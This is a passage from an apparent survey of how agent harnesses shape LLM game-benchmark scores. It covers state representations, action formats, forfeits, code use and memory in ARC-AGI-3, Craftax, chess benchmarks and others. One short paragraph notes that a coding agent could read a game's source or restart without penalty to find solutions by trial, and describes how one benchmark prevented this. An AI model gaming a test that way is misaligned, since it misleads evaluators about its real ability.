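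Five episodes is a small sample, but the result is more convincing because the grid came first for all three models. If the formats made no difference and the models' results were independent, this would happen only about once in 27 times. The results aren't fully independent, because the models played the same five worlds.

The researchers suggest that the grid helps because the model doesn't have to rebuild a map from coordinates or identify objects by sight. This is plausible but may not explain the whole gap. The maximum reward is 226 points, so 0.3% is less than one point per episode. A model as capable as Sol should be able to look up (0, −1) and see that it contains a tree. A score this low could have a more specific cause, such as the model treating y as increasing upward. Replaying the episodes would be a good way to check.

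Some of the grid's advantage could also come from the line beside it that gives the player's row and column. The harness's Guided Memory stores landmarks by row and column, and neither the list nor the image states the player's own. Agents with those formats could have found it harder to record where the water was and return to it, though they may not have lacked the information entirely, because the harness gives agents a summary of the coordinates they have visited.

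Memory support helped more when the model reasoned more. With the grid and the simpler Basic harness, Sol's score levelled off near 11% as its reasoning effort increased, but with Guided Memory it kept rising and reached 15.8% at maximum effort. Creus Castanyer and colleagues conclude that additional reasoning helps Sol use the stored notes and the guide. The effect of format may also depend on effort, because a model with more time to reason could rebuild the map from the list. The formats were compared only at high effort, so that comparison can't show whether this is the case. GPT-6 Astra reached 51.4% in a single exploratory episode with the grid, Guided Memory and maximum effort.

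### Redrawing older benchmarks

The same group redrew four of BALROG's games as grids of symbols and tested five models on each. BALROG's original text describes objects in BabyAI and Baba Is AI by their position relative to the player, and objects in Crafter by distance and direction. With the grids, 12 of the 20 average scores rose, five stayed the same and three fell. The improvement was clearest in Crafter, where all five models scored higher. If scores were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur about 3.5% of the time. The true probability is probably higher, because different models' scores on the same game tend to rise or fall together.

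The largest gain was Astra's 20 points on MiniHack. BALROG already included a text map of that game, so the gain can't come from replacing prose with a map. It may come from how the new map labels its symbols, or partly from luck. Differences in grid design can also affect scores.

Agentick, by Creus Castanyer, Castro and Berseth, tested four small Qwen models, the largest with 4 billion parameters, with the game state shown either as a text grid or in sentences. Each model played both with and without being asked to reason briefly before acting. Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0 and a hand-written reference program gets 1. With the grid, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.023 when it had to answer immediately and 0.228 when it could reason first. With sentences and reasoning, it scored 0.181.

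The reasoning prompt multiplied this model's score by ten, while using a grid instead of sentences raised it by about a quarter. The 95% confidence interval for the grid's score of 0.228 is 0.16 to 0.29, which includes the score for sentences. But the grid did better throughout the comparison, and every condition used the same tasks and seeds, so a real advantage is more likely than that interval suggests. The cause of the advantage is less clear. The sentences in the key-and-door example omit the walls, and a model without that information will navigate worse however well it understands the sentences.

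Training can remove the need for written reasoning. Agentick trained Qwen3.5-4B on 250,000 examples that each paired a text grid with the reference program's action. The trained model scored 0.447 without reasoning and 0.444 with it, so a small model can evidently learn to choose good moves directly from a grid. Some of the differences between formats in models without this training may therefore reflect how often each format appeared in their training data.

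### Images against text

Text seems a safer choice than images for a language model, and one experiment with models from 2025 partly supports this. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared image versions of four puzzles from *VisGym*, their set of 17 environments for models that accept images, with versions drawn entirely in text characters. They tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two open-weight models, Qwen3-VL-235B and GLM-4.5V.

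GPT-5 did much better with text on most of the puzzles, often with three to four times the success rate. Wang and colleagues infer that GPT-5's main difficulty was seeing the puzzle, since it could plan well enough once it had the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved on one puzzle, got worse on another and showed no significant change on the other two. The open-weight models struggled with both versions.

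The exception was Matchstick Equation, in which the player moves matchsticks to correct an equation. All four models did substantially better with the image. The text version draws each digit out of many characters spread over several lines, with irregular shapes and spacing, so the model has to recognise a picture made of punctuation. Converting an image to text helps when the text identifies the objects, as in the other puzzles, where a character can stand for a whole object.

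The models also had trouble reading the images. Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 pairs of pictures, each pair showing a puzzle's starting position and its solution, and asked whether the two looked exactly the same. It wrongly answered yes 57% of the time for Matchstick Equation, 80% for a puzzle about ordering zoomed-in views of a picture, and only 2% for reassembling a jigsaw. In another of their experiments, showing the solution in advance helped on average but made GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro worse on the matchstick and zooming puzzles. The models often stopped early with the puzzle visibly unsolved, apparently because they made the same mistake and judged that the position already matched the solution.

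Text can also help alongside an image. VisGym normally reports in words what an action did, for instance that the player hit a wall. When the researchers removed these messages in four environments, every model's average success fell. The models often failed to infer from an unchanged picture that the player had hit a wall.

More recent results on ARC-AGI-3 show much higher scores with images. ARC Prize's official harness presents each 64-by-64 frame as a text grid, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33 on the 25 public games with it. When Han and colleagues replaced the text with images, Sol scored 47.32. They also ran the model through a different interface, so they treat the official score as an outside reference, and the 34-point gap isn't a controlled measure of the effect of images.

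Much of the gain may come from the fact that images use fewer tokens, which lets the agent keep more of its history. An action in ARC-AGI-3 can produce an animation, and the harness keeps up to seven frames of it. Seven frames take about 28,000 tokens as text and 2,200 as images. The official harness drops the oldest turns once the history exceeds 175,000 tokens, so it has room for about six such turns as text, compared with almost 80 as images.

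Han and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison in their own harness, VISTA, which stores every frame and lets the model retrieve old ones, enlarge any part of them and read the colours of chosen pixels as numbers. With images, Sol scored 99.00, and two repeat runs gave 98.90 and 99.23. Sol scored about the same with text grids instead of images and the rest of the harness unchanged, but it needed slightly more actions. The text version used 71.9 million tokens per game, compared with 30.7 million for images.

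Sol can play these games well from either format, but this result can't show which is easier to read, because scores this close to the maximum leave little room for a difference. The harness also has a tool that returns enlarged images, and if it stayed available in the text condition, the agent could still look at pictures. In the image condition, another tool reads pixel colours as numbers, so the model can turn any part of an image back into text. An earlier version of the agent, with images and written notes but no tools for inspecting frames, scored 70.05. Adding stored frames and enlargement raised this to 94.10, and adding the pixel-reading tool raised it to 99.00.

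The clarity of the image also affects performance. Reducing its width from 512 to 256 pixels made little difference, but performance fell at 128 pixels. When the group rendered the same games in three dimensions, Sol's score fell to 84.12 and it took 20,640 actions instead of 9,126. Sol was released after the public games, so its training data may have included them, and its scores on new games could be lower in every format.

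### What agents learn about earlier rounds

Some games have no map, and the state representation consists mainly of what the harness reports about earlier rounds. Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025), in *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, varied this report in a traffic game. Eighteen GPT-4o agents chose routes through a small road network for 40 rounds.

In one version, agents choose between two routes, and each agent's cost on a route with $n$ agents is $10n + 210$. In equilibrium, when no agent can gain by switching alone, nine agents take each route and each has a cost of 300. Another version adds a bridge, which lets an agent combine the lower-cost halves of both routes. Taking the bridge lowers an agent's cost by at least 30 whatever the others do, so in equilibrium all 18 agents take it. Each agent's cost is then 360, higher than without the bridge. This is Braess's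 paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey worse.

The agents received either the full transcript of the game, including their own earlier replies, or a summary of past rounds. The history included either their payoffs or their regret, which is how much more they would have earned that round by taking the best route. It also showed either everyone's routes or only their own. The table shows the average number of agents, out of 18, on the bridge route.

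| Contents of the history | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, everyone's routes | 4.74 | 10.88 |
| Payoffs, own routes only | 8.25 | 15.90 |
| Regret, everyone's routes | 9.90 | 17.36 |
| Regret, own routes only | 17.52 | 17.71 |

In an earlier experiment with 18 people, an average of 14.82 took the bridge.

Both the form of the state and the information in it affected the results. An agent that sees everyone's routes can work out its regret from the rules, so showing regret instead of payoffs mainly saves it a calculation. The number of agents on the bridge still rose from 4.74 to 9.90 with the transcript and from 10.88 to 17.36 with the summary. An agent that sees only its own routes and payoffs can't always work out what it missed, so regret gives it new information. In that case the number rose from 8.25 to 17.52 with the transcript, but only from 15.90 to 17.71 with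 the summary.

Extra information sometimes made play worse by this measure. In every pair of conditions, agents that saw everyone's routes were less likely to take the bridge than agents that saw only their own. Seeing their own earlier replies didn't help agents either. Goodyear and colleagues think the full transcript makes agents short-sighted.

In a typical round of the game without a bridge, the emptier road had only about 15% of the agents when they saw full transcripts and about 40% when they saw summaries, compared with 50% in equilibrium. The averages over many rounds don't show this imbalance, because they are close to an even split in most conditions.

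The best format depends on what the experimenter wants to measure. Goodyear and colleagues looked for play close to equilibrium, and summaries produced more of it. But the bridge equilibrium is bad for everyone, so summaries generally also lowered the agents' payoffs in that game. A benchmark that scored the same runs by average payoff would tend to reverse the ranking of the formats.

### Misreading the state or choosing badly

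When an agent makes a bad move, it may have misread the state, or read it correctly and chosen badly. A clearer display could fix a misreading but might not help with a bad choice. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tried to tell the two apart by asking a model separate questions about the same frozen state. In one question, they asked it to choose the next action from a list of all the legal ones. In the others, they asked for facts, such as whether the last action had worked or what the agent was carrying.

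The study used 19,663 states from ALFWorld, BabyAI, TextWorld and several settings outside games, such as customer service. Most of the 18 systems score a list of options in one pass, without writing any reasoning. For comparison, the study included GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasons first. The table shows percentages for three of the systems. JEV is a commercial model that scores options in one pass, and Gemma-4-31B is an ordinary open-weight model with its reasoning switched off.

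| | JEV | Gemma-4-31B | GPT-6.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose a correct action | 76.3 | 81.1 | 88.4 |
| Answered every factual question correctly | 83.3 | 88.8 | 94.3 |
| Wrong action when all facts were right | 20.8 | 17.2 | 10.5 |
| Wrong action when at least one fact was wrong | 38.1 | 32.2 | 29.9 |
| Share of wrong actions that came with all facts right | 73.1 | 80.9 | 85.2 |

Li and colleagues emphasise the bottom row. For the six most accurate systems, between 73% and 85% of wrong actions occurred in states where the system had every measured fact right, and this share tended to grow with accuracy. These figures partly reflect how rarely the systems had a fact wrong. GPT-6.1 did so in fewer than 6% of states, so most of its errors would fall in the rest even if misreading were very harmful. The two rows above are a better guide to the harm. GPT-6.1 was nearly three times as likely to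 choose a wrong action when it had a fact wrong, although harder states may cause both kinds of mistake.

If a model answers the questions correctly and then takes an action marked wrong, that doesn't prove it chose badly. The questions may have missed the fact that mattered, and the answer key sometimes left out moves that were as good as the ones it listed. A full search found that such moves made up 34% of GPT-6.1's errors of this kind in ALFWorld and 96% in TextWorld.

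To remove these doubts, the group generated 1,200 states in which a few facts fully determine the right action. Each state came with four rules in order, and the model had to apply the first one whose condition held. The relevant facts were scattered through a record of earlier events. JEV answered nearly all the factual questions correctly, and it always chose the right action when it received just the list of facts. It chose correctly only 79.1% of the time when it received the full record. Adding JEV's own earlier answers to the record raised this to 96.8%. Those answers contained nothing that wasn't already in the record, so the improvement came only from how the information was presented.

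GPT-6.1, by contrast, was right 92.8% of the time from the full record and 100% from the list of facts, but adding its own answers made almost no difference. Most of its errors were in reading. In 60 of the 86, it had at least one relevant fact wrong, and its summaries repeated the mistakes.

In ALFWorld's household tasks, summarizing the state helped JEV less than stating the next sub-goal. JEV chose correctly in 71.6% of 644 states. A correct summary of where things were and what remained to be done added 5.3 percentage points, while stating the next sub-goal, such as fetching an object, added 16.3. JEV's errors came mostly from failing to work out the next step rather than from misreading the room. GPT-6.1 started at 95.3%, and no addition raised its score by more than 2.5 points.

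Even a correct summary can lower accuracy. In some of these states, the agent had already seen one of the objects it needed but not another. When the summary included the places it hadn't searched yet, Gemma went to search them when it should have fetched the object it had seen. Its accuracy on those states fell from 65.9% to 34.1%.

All of these tests used text and single decisions, so they don't measure how often models misread images or how misreadings build up over an episode. The same method would work for both. Asking GPT-5.6 Sol what is directly in front of the player, in each of the three Craftax formats, would be an easy way to check whether the coordinate list caused misreadings.

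### What holds across models and games

The most consistent finding is that agents do better with a grid that gives each object one symbol than with coordinates or prose. This held for three models in Craftax, five in Crafter and the small Qwen models in Agentick, and only three of the 20 BALROG averages showed the opposite. This is a good reason to use such a grid when a game has a map, but it is weaker evidence that models find grids easier to read, because in Craftax and Agentick the grid also contained facts that the alternative lacked.

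Results for images and text follow no such pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol scored three times as high with a text grid as with pixels in Craftax, but did equally well with either on ARC-AGI-3. Since the model is the same, the difference must come from the games or the harnesses. A Craftax picture contains small drawings, changing light and a panel of numbers, while an ARC-AGI-3 frame consists of flat coloured squares. In VISTA the model could also enlarge details it couldn't make out, and it reasoned at maximum effort. Text had a clearer advantage for older models, as in VisGym's results for GPT-5 and in lmgame-Bench, where a text table of the board helped o4-mini at Sokoban.

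Collecting the relevant facts in one place helped GPT-4o in the traffic game and JEV on the generated states, but GPT-6.1 gained nothing from a summary of its own. This kind of help probably matters less as models improve. Format can still matter for strong models, though, since Astra did better on MiniHack with a redrawn map.

A better experiment on form would include the same information in each format. In Craftax, researchers could add the player's absolute position to the coordinate list and give grass and path separate symbols in the grid. They could then run each format with and without the position line. If the list with positions scored about as well as the grid, the original gap was mostly due to the difference in information. If it still scored near 0.3%, the form of the list would be the more likely cause.

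## Action formats, illegal moves and the use of code

A model can pick a good move and still lose because the harness can't parse the reply, or because the game state has changed before the reply arrives. An interface can also raise the score by doing part of the work for the model.

### Free text and fixed lists

Some games accept free text, and a command can fail because of a synonym, as with ALFWorld's cabinets. Other games offer a fixed list of actions, and the model picks one by number, by name or through a function call. A function call is a structured request that developers train their models to produce. *GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 34 browser games, offers every action as a function call in the format used by each model's provider. This reduces the risk that a model loses points because of unfamiliar syntax.

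Formatting failures can be common even in a game with a standard notation. In *ChessArena* (2025), 51.1% of replies from OpenAI's o3 had an invalid format in the standard mode of play, compared with 7.4% in a "blindfold" mode. Illegal moves were rare in both modes, at 1.6% and 2.1%. Most of o3's failed replies in the standard mode are therefore weak evidence of how well it plays chess.

The number of available actions can also matter. *LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested models against an opponent that moves at random. On each turn, the model could look at the board, request the legal moves, or make a move. A score of 100% means the model won every game, and 50% means equal wins and losses. When the researchers put the board and legal moves in the prompt and left making a move as the only action, o4-mini rose from 73.3% to 96.7% and Grok 3 Mini from 61.7% to 71.7%, both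 at low reasoning effort. Both models could already request this information before the change. With 30 games per condition, o4-mini's gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but Grok 3 Mini's could be.

### Listing the legal moves

A list of legal moves prevents some wasted replies, but it also gives the model information. A chess player who sees only two legal moves can guess that the king is in check. In a game with hidden rules, a new entry in the list is a clue about how the game works.

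*ChessArena* tests Qwen3-8B-Chess, a small model adapted for chess, with and without the list of legal moves. Without the list, its illegal moves rose from 0.2% to 30.7% and its rank fell from 5th to 28th. It won seven games in each condition, but the wins with the list were all checkmates, while those without it were all forfeits by the opponent.

In *LLM CHESS*, Grok 3 Mini and o4-mini both scored lower without the list of legal moves than in the baseline the appendix gives for this test, in which the model sees the board in FEN, a compact chess notation. Grok 3 Mini fell from 63.3% to 36.7% and o4-mini from 95.0% to 86.7%, though the drop for o4-mini is small enough to be chance. The paper's main text instead compares the scores without the list to the default condition, and so reports that o4-mini improved by more than 10 points.

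Some models make illegal moves even when given a list of the legal ones. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) supplied every legal move on every turn in tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and chess, and more models lost games because of illegal moves in chess than in the simpler games.

### High-level commands and low-level movements

Picking up a cup is one action in some environments and hundreds of small movements in others. GameWorld offers two action formats for the same games. The model either presses keys and moves the mouse, or names a game action, such as jumping or turning left, which a fixed program translates into the right keys.

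*Game-TARS* (2025) argues for keyboard and mouse actions over named commands, because somebody has to design new commands for every game, and an agent that relies on them can't easily move to another game. The argument for named commands is that a test of planning shouldn't depend on whether the model can click a button at exact pixel coordinates.

Gao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedLab*, measured how much difference the level of control makes. Their agents run experiments in a simulated laboratory with a robot arm and three cameras. In 30 of the 35 tasks, the agent has to determine something specific, such as the stiffness of a spring or the concentration of an acid. The researchers defined three levels of control:

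- T0 gives the agent the camera images and the state of the robot. The agent sets the angles of the arm's joints and opens or closes the gripper. A calculator converts a hand position into joint angles but doesn't check for collisions.
- T1 adds a tool for outlining objects in the images, exact distances to visible surfaces, and software that plans a path around obstacles.
- T2 adds ready-made skills for locating, grasping, carrying, placing, pressing, pushing and sliding objects.

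The table shows success rates in percent on the 30 tasks. The group ran T2 only for the four weaker agents.

| Agent | T0 | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.3 | 53.3 | not run |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.0 | 46.7 | not run |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 28.3 | 30.0 | not run |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10.0 | 13.3 | 40.0 |
| Kimi K3 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 3.3 | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.0 | 3.3 | 13.3 |

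No agent did worse at T1 than at T0, but the gains were at most 10 points, or three tasks. The skills in T2 helped much more. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at T2 matched GPT-6 Astra at T0, so a table that left out the control levels would show the two models as equals. The skills came from the successful runs of the GPT and Claude agents, so DeepSeek's T2 score partly reflects the work of stronger models.

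On five of the tasks, the group gave three agents tools that always succeeded at physically possible operations, such as moving a part to a named place. The agents still had to plan the experiment and read the instruments through the cameras. Success rose from 20% to 90% for Astra, from 0% to 80% for DeepSeek and from 0% to 70% for Kimi K3. Written instructions with the method and formulas, but without these tools, changed none of the three scores. DeepSeek's main difficulty on these tasks is therefore handling the equipment, and its T0 score alone doesn't show that it can't do school physics.

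Coarse actions can also lower scores, because the agent can't correct itself partway through an action. *GTAGym* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt missions from the video game Grand Theft Auto V in a 3D environment where the agent chooses how long to hold down each key. It tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 103 tasks with three limits on that time. The agent succeeded on 66.3% of tasks with a limit of half a second, 62.1% with one second and 60.5% with two. These differences amount to only a few tasks, so chance could explain them. The agent's behaviour changed more clearly. With the two-second limit, it held a key for more than one second in two thirds of its actions, although it could have chosen shorter ones.

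### Lost turns, retries and forfeits

Harnesses handle unusable replies in very different ways. The mildest response is to ask the model again. Another is to let the turn pass, which does little harm in a puzzle but can be fatal when a ball is falling towards the player. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026), a set of 20 Atari games, does this by replacing an invalid reply with an action that does nothing.

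A harness could also replace an illegal move with a random legal one. This might raise weak models' scores, since random play sometimes beats them. In lmgame-Bench, for example, it beat an unaided GPT-4o at 2048.

The harshest response is to declare the game lost, usually after several attempts. Suppose that each reply is unusable with probability $p$, independently of the others, and that the harness allows $k$ attempts per move. The chance of getting through $n$ moves without a forfeit is

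$$(1-p^k)^n.$$

A model that fails on 5% of its attempts would complete 13% of 40-move games if it had one attempt per move, and 99.5% if it had three. If it failed on 50% of its attempts, it would complete 0.5% of games with three attempts per move and 96% with ten. *LLM CHESS* allows three attempts at each step, while *SPIN-Bench* ends the game after ten illegal moves in a row. Retries probably help less than these figures suggest, because the calculation treats attempts as independent, and a model that has misunderstood the format is likely to repeat its mistake.

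Forfeits can dominate a published score. In *LLM CHESS*, DeepSeek-R1 played 30 games against the random opponent. It won 7, drew 5 and never got checkmated, but it lost the other 18 because it failed to produce a valid action in time. By the benchmark's formula, its score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{7-18}{30}+\frac{1}{2}\approx 32\%.$$

Excluding the forfeited games would give 79%. That may be too high, since the model might have played worse in the games it forfeited, but the 32% clearly doesn't measure chess strength alone. The 29 models without special reasoning training lost an average of 72% of their games this way, so their ranking largely reflects how well they follow the protocol.

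Forfeits still measure something useful, because a deployed agent must produce valid commands, and Kolasani and colleagues deliberately test instruction-following as well as chess. But a single score that combines the two doesn't show which problem a model has. Readers can tell when the rates of unreadable replies, illegal moves and ordinary losses are published separately, as *ChessArena* does for the first two.

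### Messages about what happened

After a move, the environment can return only the new state, or it can also describe the result in words. In VisGym, a set of visual puzzles, removing these descriptions lowered every model's average success.

Fu and colleagues tested a similar change in November 2026. AtariBench normally tells the model when it gains or loses points or loses a life. The group removed these messages in four games but kept the images, the record of past actions and the selection of earlier scenes. Two Gemini models played each game for 30 seconds on each of ten seeds. The table shows average scores with standard errors. Higher scores are better, including for Fishing Derby, where the scores are negative.

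| Model | Game | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Breakout | 4.5 ± 0.2 | 4.7 ± 0.3 |
| | Air Raid | 225.0 ± 23.9 | 215.0 ± 29.6 |
| | Pacman | 31.6 ± 5.4 | 26.7 ± 3.1 |
| | Fishing Derby | −8.4 ± 1.8 | −8.6 ± 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Breakout | 2.3 ± 0.3 | 1.5 ± 0.3 |
| | Air Raid | 255.0 ± 45.3 | 282.5 ± 30.1 |
| | Pacman | 18.0 ± 3.6 | 18.0 ± 2.6 |
| | Fishing Derby | −9.0 ± 1.3 | −11.8 ± 0.2 |

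The messages significantly helped the weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in Breakout and Fishing Derby. The group detected no effect for Gemini 3.1 Pro in any game. They made eight comparisons without correcting for the number of tests. Two or more would come out significant about 6% of the time even if the messages had no effect. Ten seeds may also be too few to detect a moderate benefit for the stronger model, for example in Pacman.

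The result for Breakout is more convincing because the transcripts show how the message helps. After losing a ball, the player has to press start to serve another. Flash sometimes didn't notice that the ball was gone and did nothing for the rest of the 30 seconds. The message that a new life had begun prompted it to press start.

Old messages can also mislead an agent. In the shooting game Assault, GPT-5.4 Mini took an old message about points as evidence that its latest shots were hitting, and kept firing after the target had moved away. An AI judge attributed 22.4% of the visible failures in two weaker model settings to relying on old text in this way, compared with 4.9% in two stronger ones.

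### Whether the game waits

Most of these benchmarks pause the game while the model generates its next action. Without the pause, a character could fall off a platform during the several seconds the model takes to output a jump. GameWorld pauses by default for this reason, but Ouyang and colleagues also built a version that keeps running.

On Chen and colleagues' 103 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's success rate fell from 62.1% to 39.8%, a loss of 23 tasks, when the environment no longer paused while the model computed its next action. Its success rate fell to zero on tasks that involved following a target, intercepting a vehicle or escaping the police. It still completed every task that involved walking to a destination or moving around indoors, where little happens while the model computes its next action.

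Tasks with moving targets account for less than half of the drop. Sol had completed only about 10 of them with the game paused, because interception and escape were already hard. The other 13 or so lost tasks must have been driving and water tasks, since Sol's scores on the remaining categories didn't change. Driving can suffer even without a pursuer because the car keeps moving between decisions.

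Real-time scores also depend on the speed of the servers that run the model. The same model could score higher on faster hardware, and more reasoning could lower its score by delaying each move. Pausing the game while the model reasons gives a better measure of the quality of its decisions, but overestimates how well the agent would drive a vehicle that keeps moving in the meantime.

### When the agent can write code

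Some harnesses let the model write and run programs, which can change what a game measures. To solve Sokoban move by move, a model has to work out where each push leads and avoid trapping a box against a wall. If it can run code, it can instead write a program that applies the rules and tries every sequence of moves, shortest first, skipping positions it has already reached. For a small puzzle, this search will find a shortest solution. The score then depends mainly on whether the model understood the rules and programmed them correctly, so a model may score well even if it can't plan ten pushes ahead on its own.

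A search program needs the game's rules, so code should help less when the agent has to discover them. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) contains 70 text games with hidden rules and goals. Each screen is a short string of characters. In the basic harness, the model sees the legal actions and chooses one per turn. The group also tested general coding agents, such as Claude Code and Kimi Code, on the 20 hardest games. These agents could use all their tools but could reach the game only through the same kind of interface.

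None of the three models that can be compared directly (Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5) did better with the coding agent than with the basic harness. There was plenty of room to improve, because the models in the basic harness solved only 9 of these 20 games between them. But most results come from one run per game, so a gain of one or two games could easily go undetected. Kimi K3 also had a larger context window with the coding agent, so the harness wasn't the only thing that changed.

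Discovering the rules seems to be the main obstacle. When Battleday and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of each game's rules, without any strategy advice, it won 69 of the 70 games, compared with 18 without the description. This fits the idea that a move-search program wouldn't have helped much, but code might still have helped in other ways, such as testing a guess about the rules against every earlier turn.

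*Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using a model to play 16 browser games, including Snake, Tetris and Flappy Bird. In one, the model writes a program in advance, and the program then plays without further model calls. In the other, the model plays directly, looking at the screen every tenth of a second. Qwen 3.6 Plus scored 0.600 with a program and 0.357 with direct play, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the worst and best results of the tested models in each game. Over ten seeds, the program needed 5 model calls per game, compared with about 2,141 for direct play.

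Writing a program does save calls, but its scores can't be compared fairly with those from direct play. The program received the correct game state from code that the researchers supplied, while the model in direct play had to read the screen. The supplied code also included helper functions, which in this benchmark can, for example, find the nearest obstacle or check whether a jump is safe. When the program had to use the model's own code for reading the screen, its score fell from 0.600 to 0.052, far below direct play. The score of GPT-5.6 Luna's program fell from 0.255 to 0.013. These results suggest that the models could write a useful strategy when the game state was supplied, but couldn't yet write a program that both read the screen and played well. The 13 models tested didn't include the strongest ones available in November 2026.

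Tong and colleagues describe writing programs as a complement to step-by-step play and restrict it to predictable games with a limited range of situations. A finished program reacts instantly but can't revise its strategy when something unexpected happens.

People disagree about whether agents should be allowed to write and run code in such tests. Supporters argue that companies deploy models with the ability to run programs, so a test that forbids this will underestimate what the deployed agent can do. People use aids too, such as the pen and paper that some human players used in DiG-bench. Recognising a search problem and writing a correct solver also takes considerable skill.

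The argument against letting agents use code is that the code replaces the ability being tested. On a planning benchmark, a search program would do the planning for the model. An agent with internet access could even download a chess engine, and the agent's rating would then measure the engine's strength. A high score obtained this way also does not reliably predict performance on tasks for which nobody can write a simulator, such as negotiating or finding a way through an unfamiliar building.

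Both views are right about different claims. A test of what an agent can accomplish should allow code, but a claim that the model itself can look ten moves ahead should be tested without it. Even removing code doesn't fully isolate the model's ability to look ahead, because a reasoning model can work through the same search in writing, only more slowly. It also matters who wrote the code, since a solver that the model wrote during the test is evidence about the model, while the skill library in EmbodiedLab and the helper functions supplied by Tong and colleagues are mostly evidence about the harness.

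A fair comparison also needs limits on what the code can access. If a program can read the game's source or restart the game without penalty, it can find the solution by trial and then submit only the successful moves. Battleday and colleagues prevented this by confining each coding agent to a single game session, so every step it spent experimenting outside the game's practice mode counted.

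## What the agent remembers between turns

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. It can use information from turn 12 at turn 200 only if the input for turn 200 includes it, so the people who design the harness largely decide what the agent remembers.

Suppose an agent in an ARC-AGI-3 game presses a key at turn 12, sees two red walls slide apart, and concludes that this key opens every red wall. The frames before and after the key press are observations, but the game never displays the rule. The model inferred it in its private reasoning, the text that a reasoning model produces before its reply and that providers usually hide from users. The table lists the main ways to carry observations and inferences into later turns. Many harnesses combine several.

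| What the harness sends again | What the model has at turn 200 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Full record of observations and replies | Both frames from turn 12 | The reasoning behind the rule, unless the model repeated it in its reply |
| Window of recent turns | The last few dozen frames | Everything from turn 12, unless a later reply repeats it |
| Summary of old turns | Perhaps "the key opens red walls" | The exact frames, and any detail the summary left out |
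| The model's own notes | Whatever the model chose to write down | Anything that didn't seem important at the time |
| Private reasoning from earlier turns | The rule, and the guesses the model rejected on the way | Nothing at first, but reasoning also fills the context window |

The full record keeps the most, but it grows quickly. If each turn adds $d$ tokens and the harness resends everything, the request at turn $t$ contains $td$ tokens, and the total over $T$ turns is

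$$d(1+2+\dots+T)=\frac{dT(T+1)}{2}.$$

An ARC-AGI-3 frame takes about 4,000 tokens. If a harness adds one frame per turn and resends the full history each time, the request at turn 200 would contain about 800,000 tokens, and all 200 requests together would total about 80 million. Eventually the harness has to drop the oldest turns (truncation) or replace them with a summary (compaction).

ARC Prize published some of the notes that GPT-6 Astra wrote while playing. One reads "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position and direction, and that it is carrying nothing. Another lists the coordinates of three controls and what each does. Notes like these can replace thousands of tokens of old frames, but only if the agent has already identified what will matter later. For example, it won't record the colour of a wall if it hasn't yet noticed that the colour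 matters.

### ARC-AGI-3 from March to December 2026

Every frontier model on the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard scored below 1% at launch in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* lists Claude Opus 4.6 ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.40%), GPT-5.4 (0.20%) and Grok 4.20 (0.10%). Scores were still low in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol got 7.8%, although the same model could finish a Pokémon game.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this to the harness. After each action, the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning. The model could still see its past moves and the accompanying short comments, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters, which is nearly as many tokens for these grids.

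OpenAI then ran the 25 public games through its own interface, which retained the model's reasoning and summarised old turns. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. It now solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. The drop in tokens supports OpenAI's explanation, since a model that can read its earlier conclusions has less to work out before each move.

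OpenAI reports only the combined effect of the two settings, so its experiment can't show how much each contributed. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning in view, so part of the gain may come from returning the model to familiar conditions rather than from the information in that reasoning. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in a better score for its own model.

ARC Prize replied that its official scores use one standard approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the two sides disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an older OpenAI-style interface that lacked some features. That headline's comparison with Opus 5 is also shaky. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives that model 30.16%, but the official leaderboard uses the 55 semi-private games, while OpenAI's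 38.3% comes from the public ones.

In September, ARC Prize published results for GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every provider and carries forward the model's visible replies, including any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the provider's own features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. The table shows the score on the semi-private games at each level of reasoning effort, and the total cost to the nearest thousand dollars.

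| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

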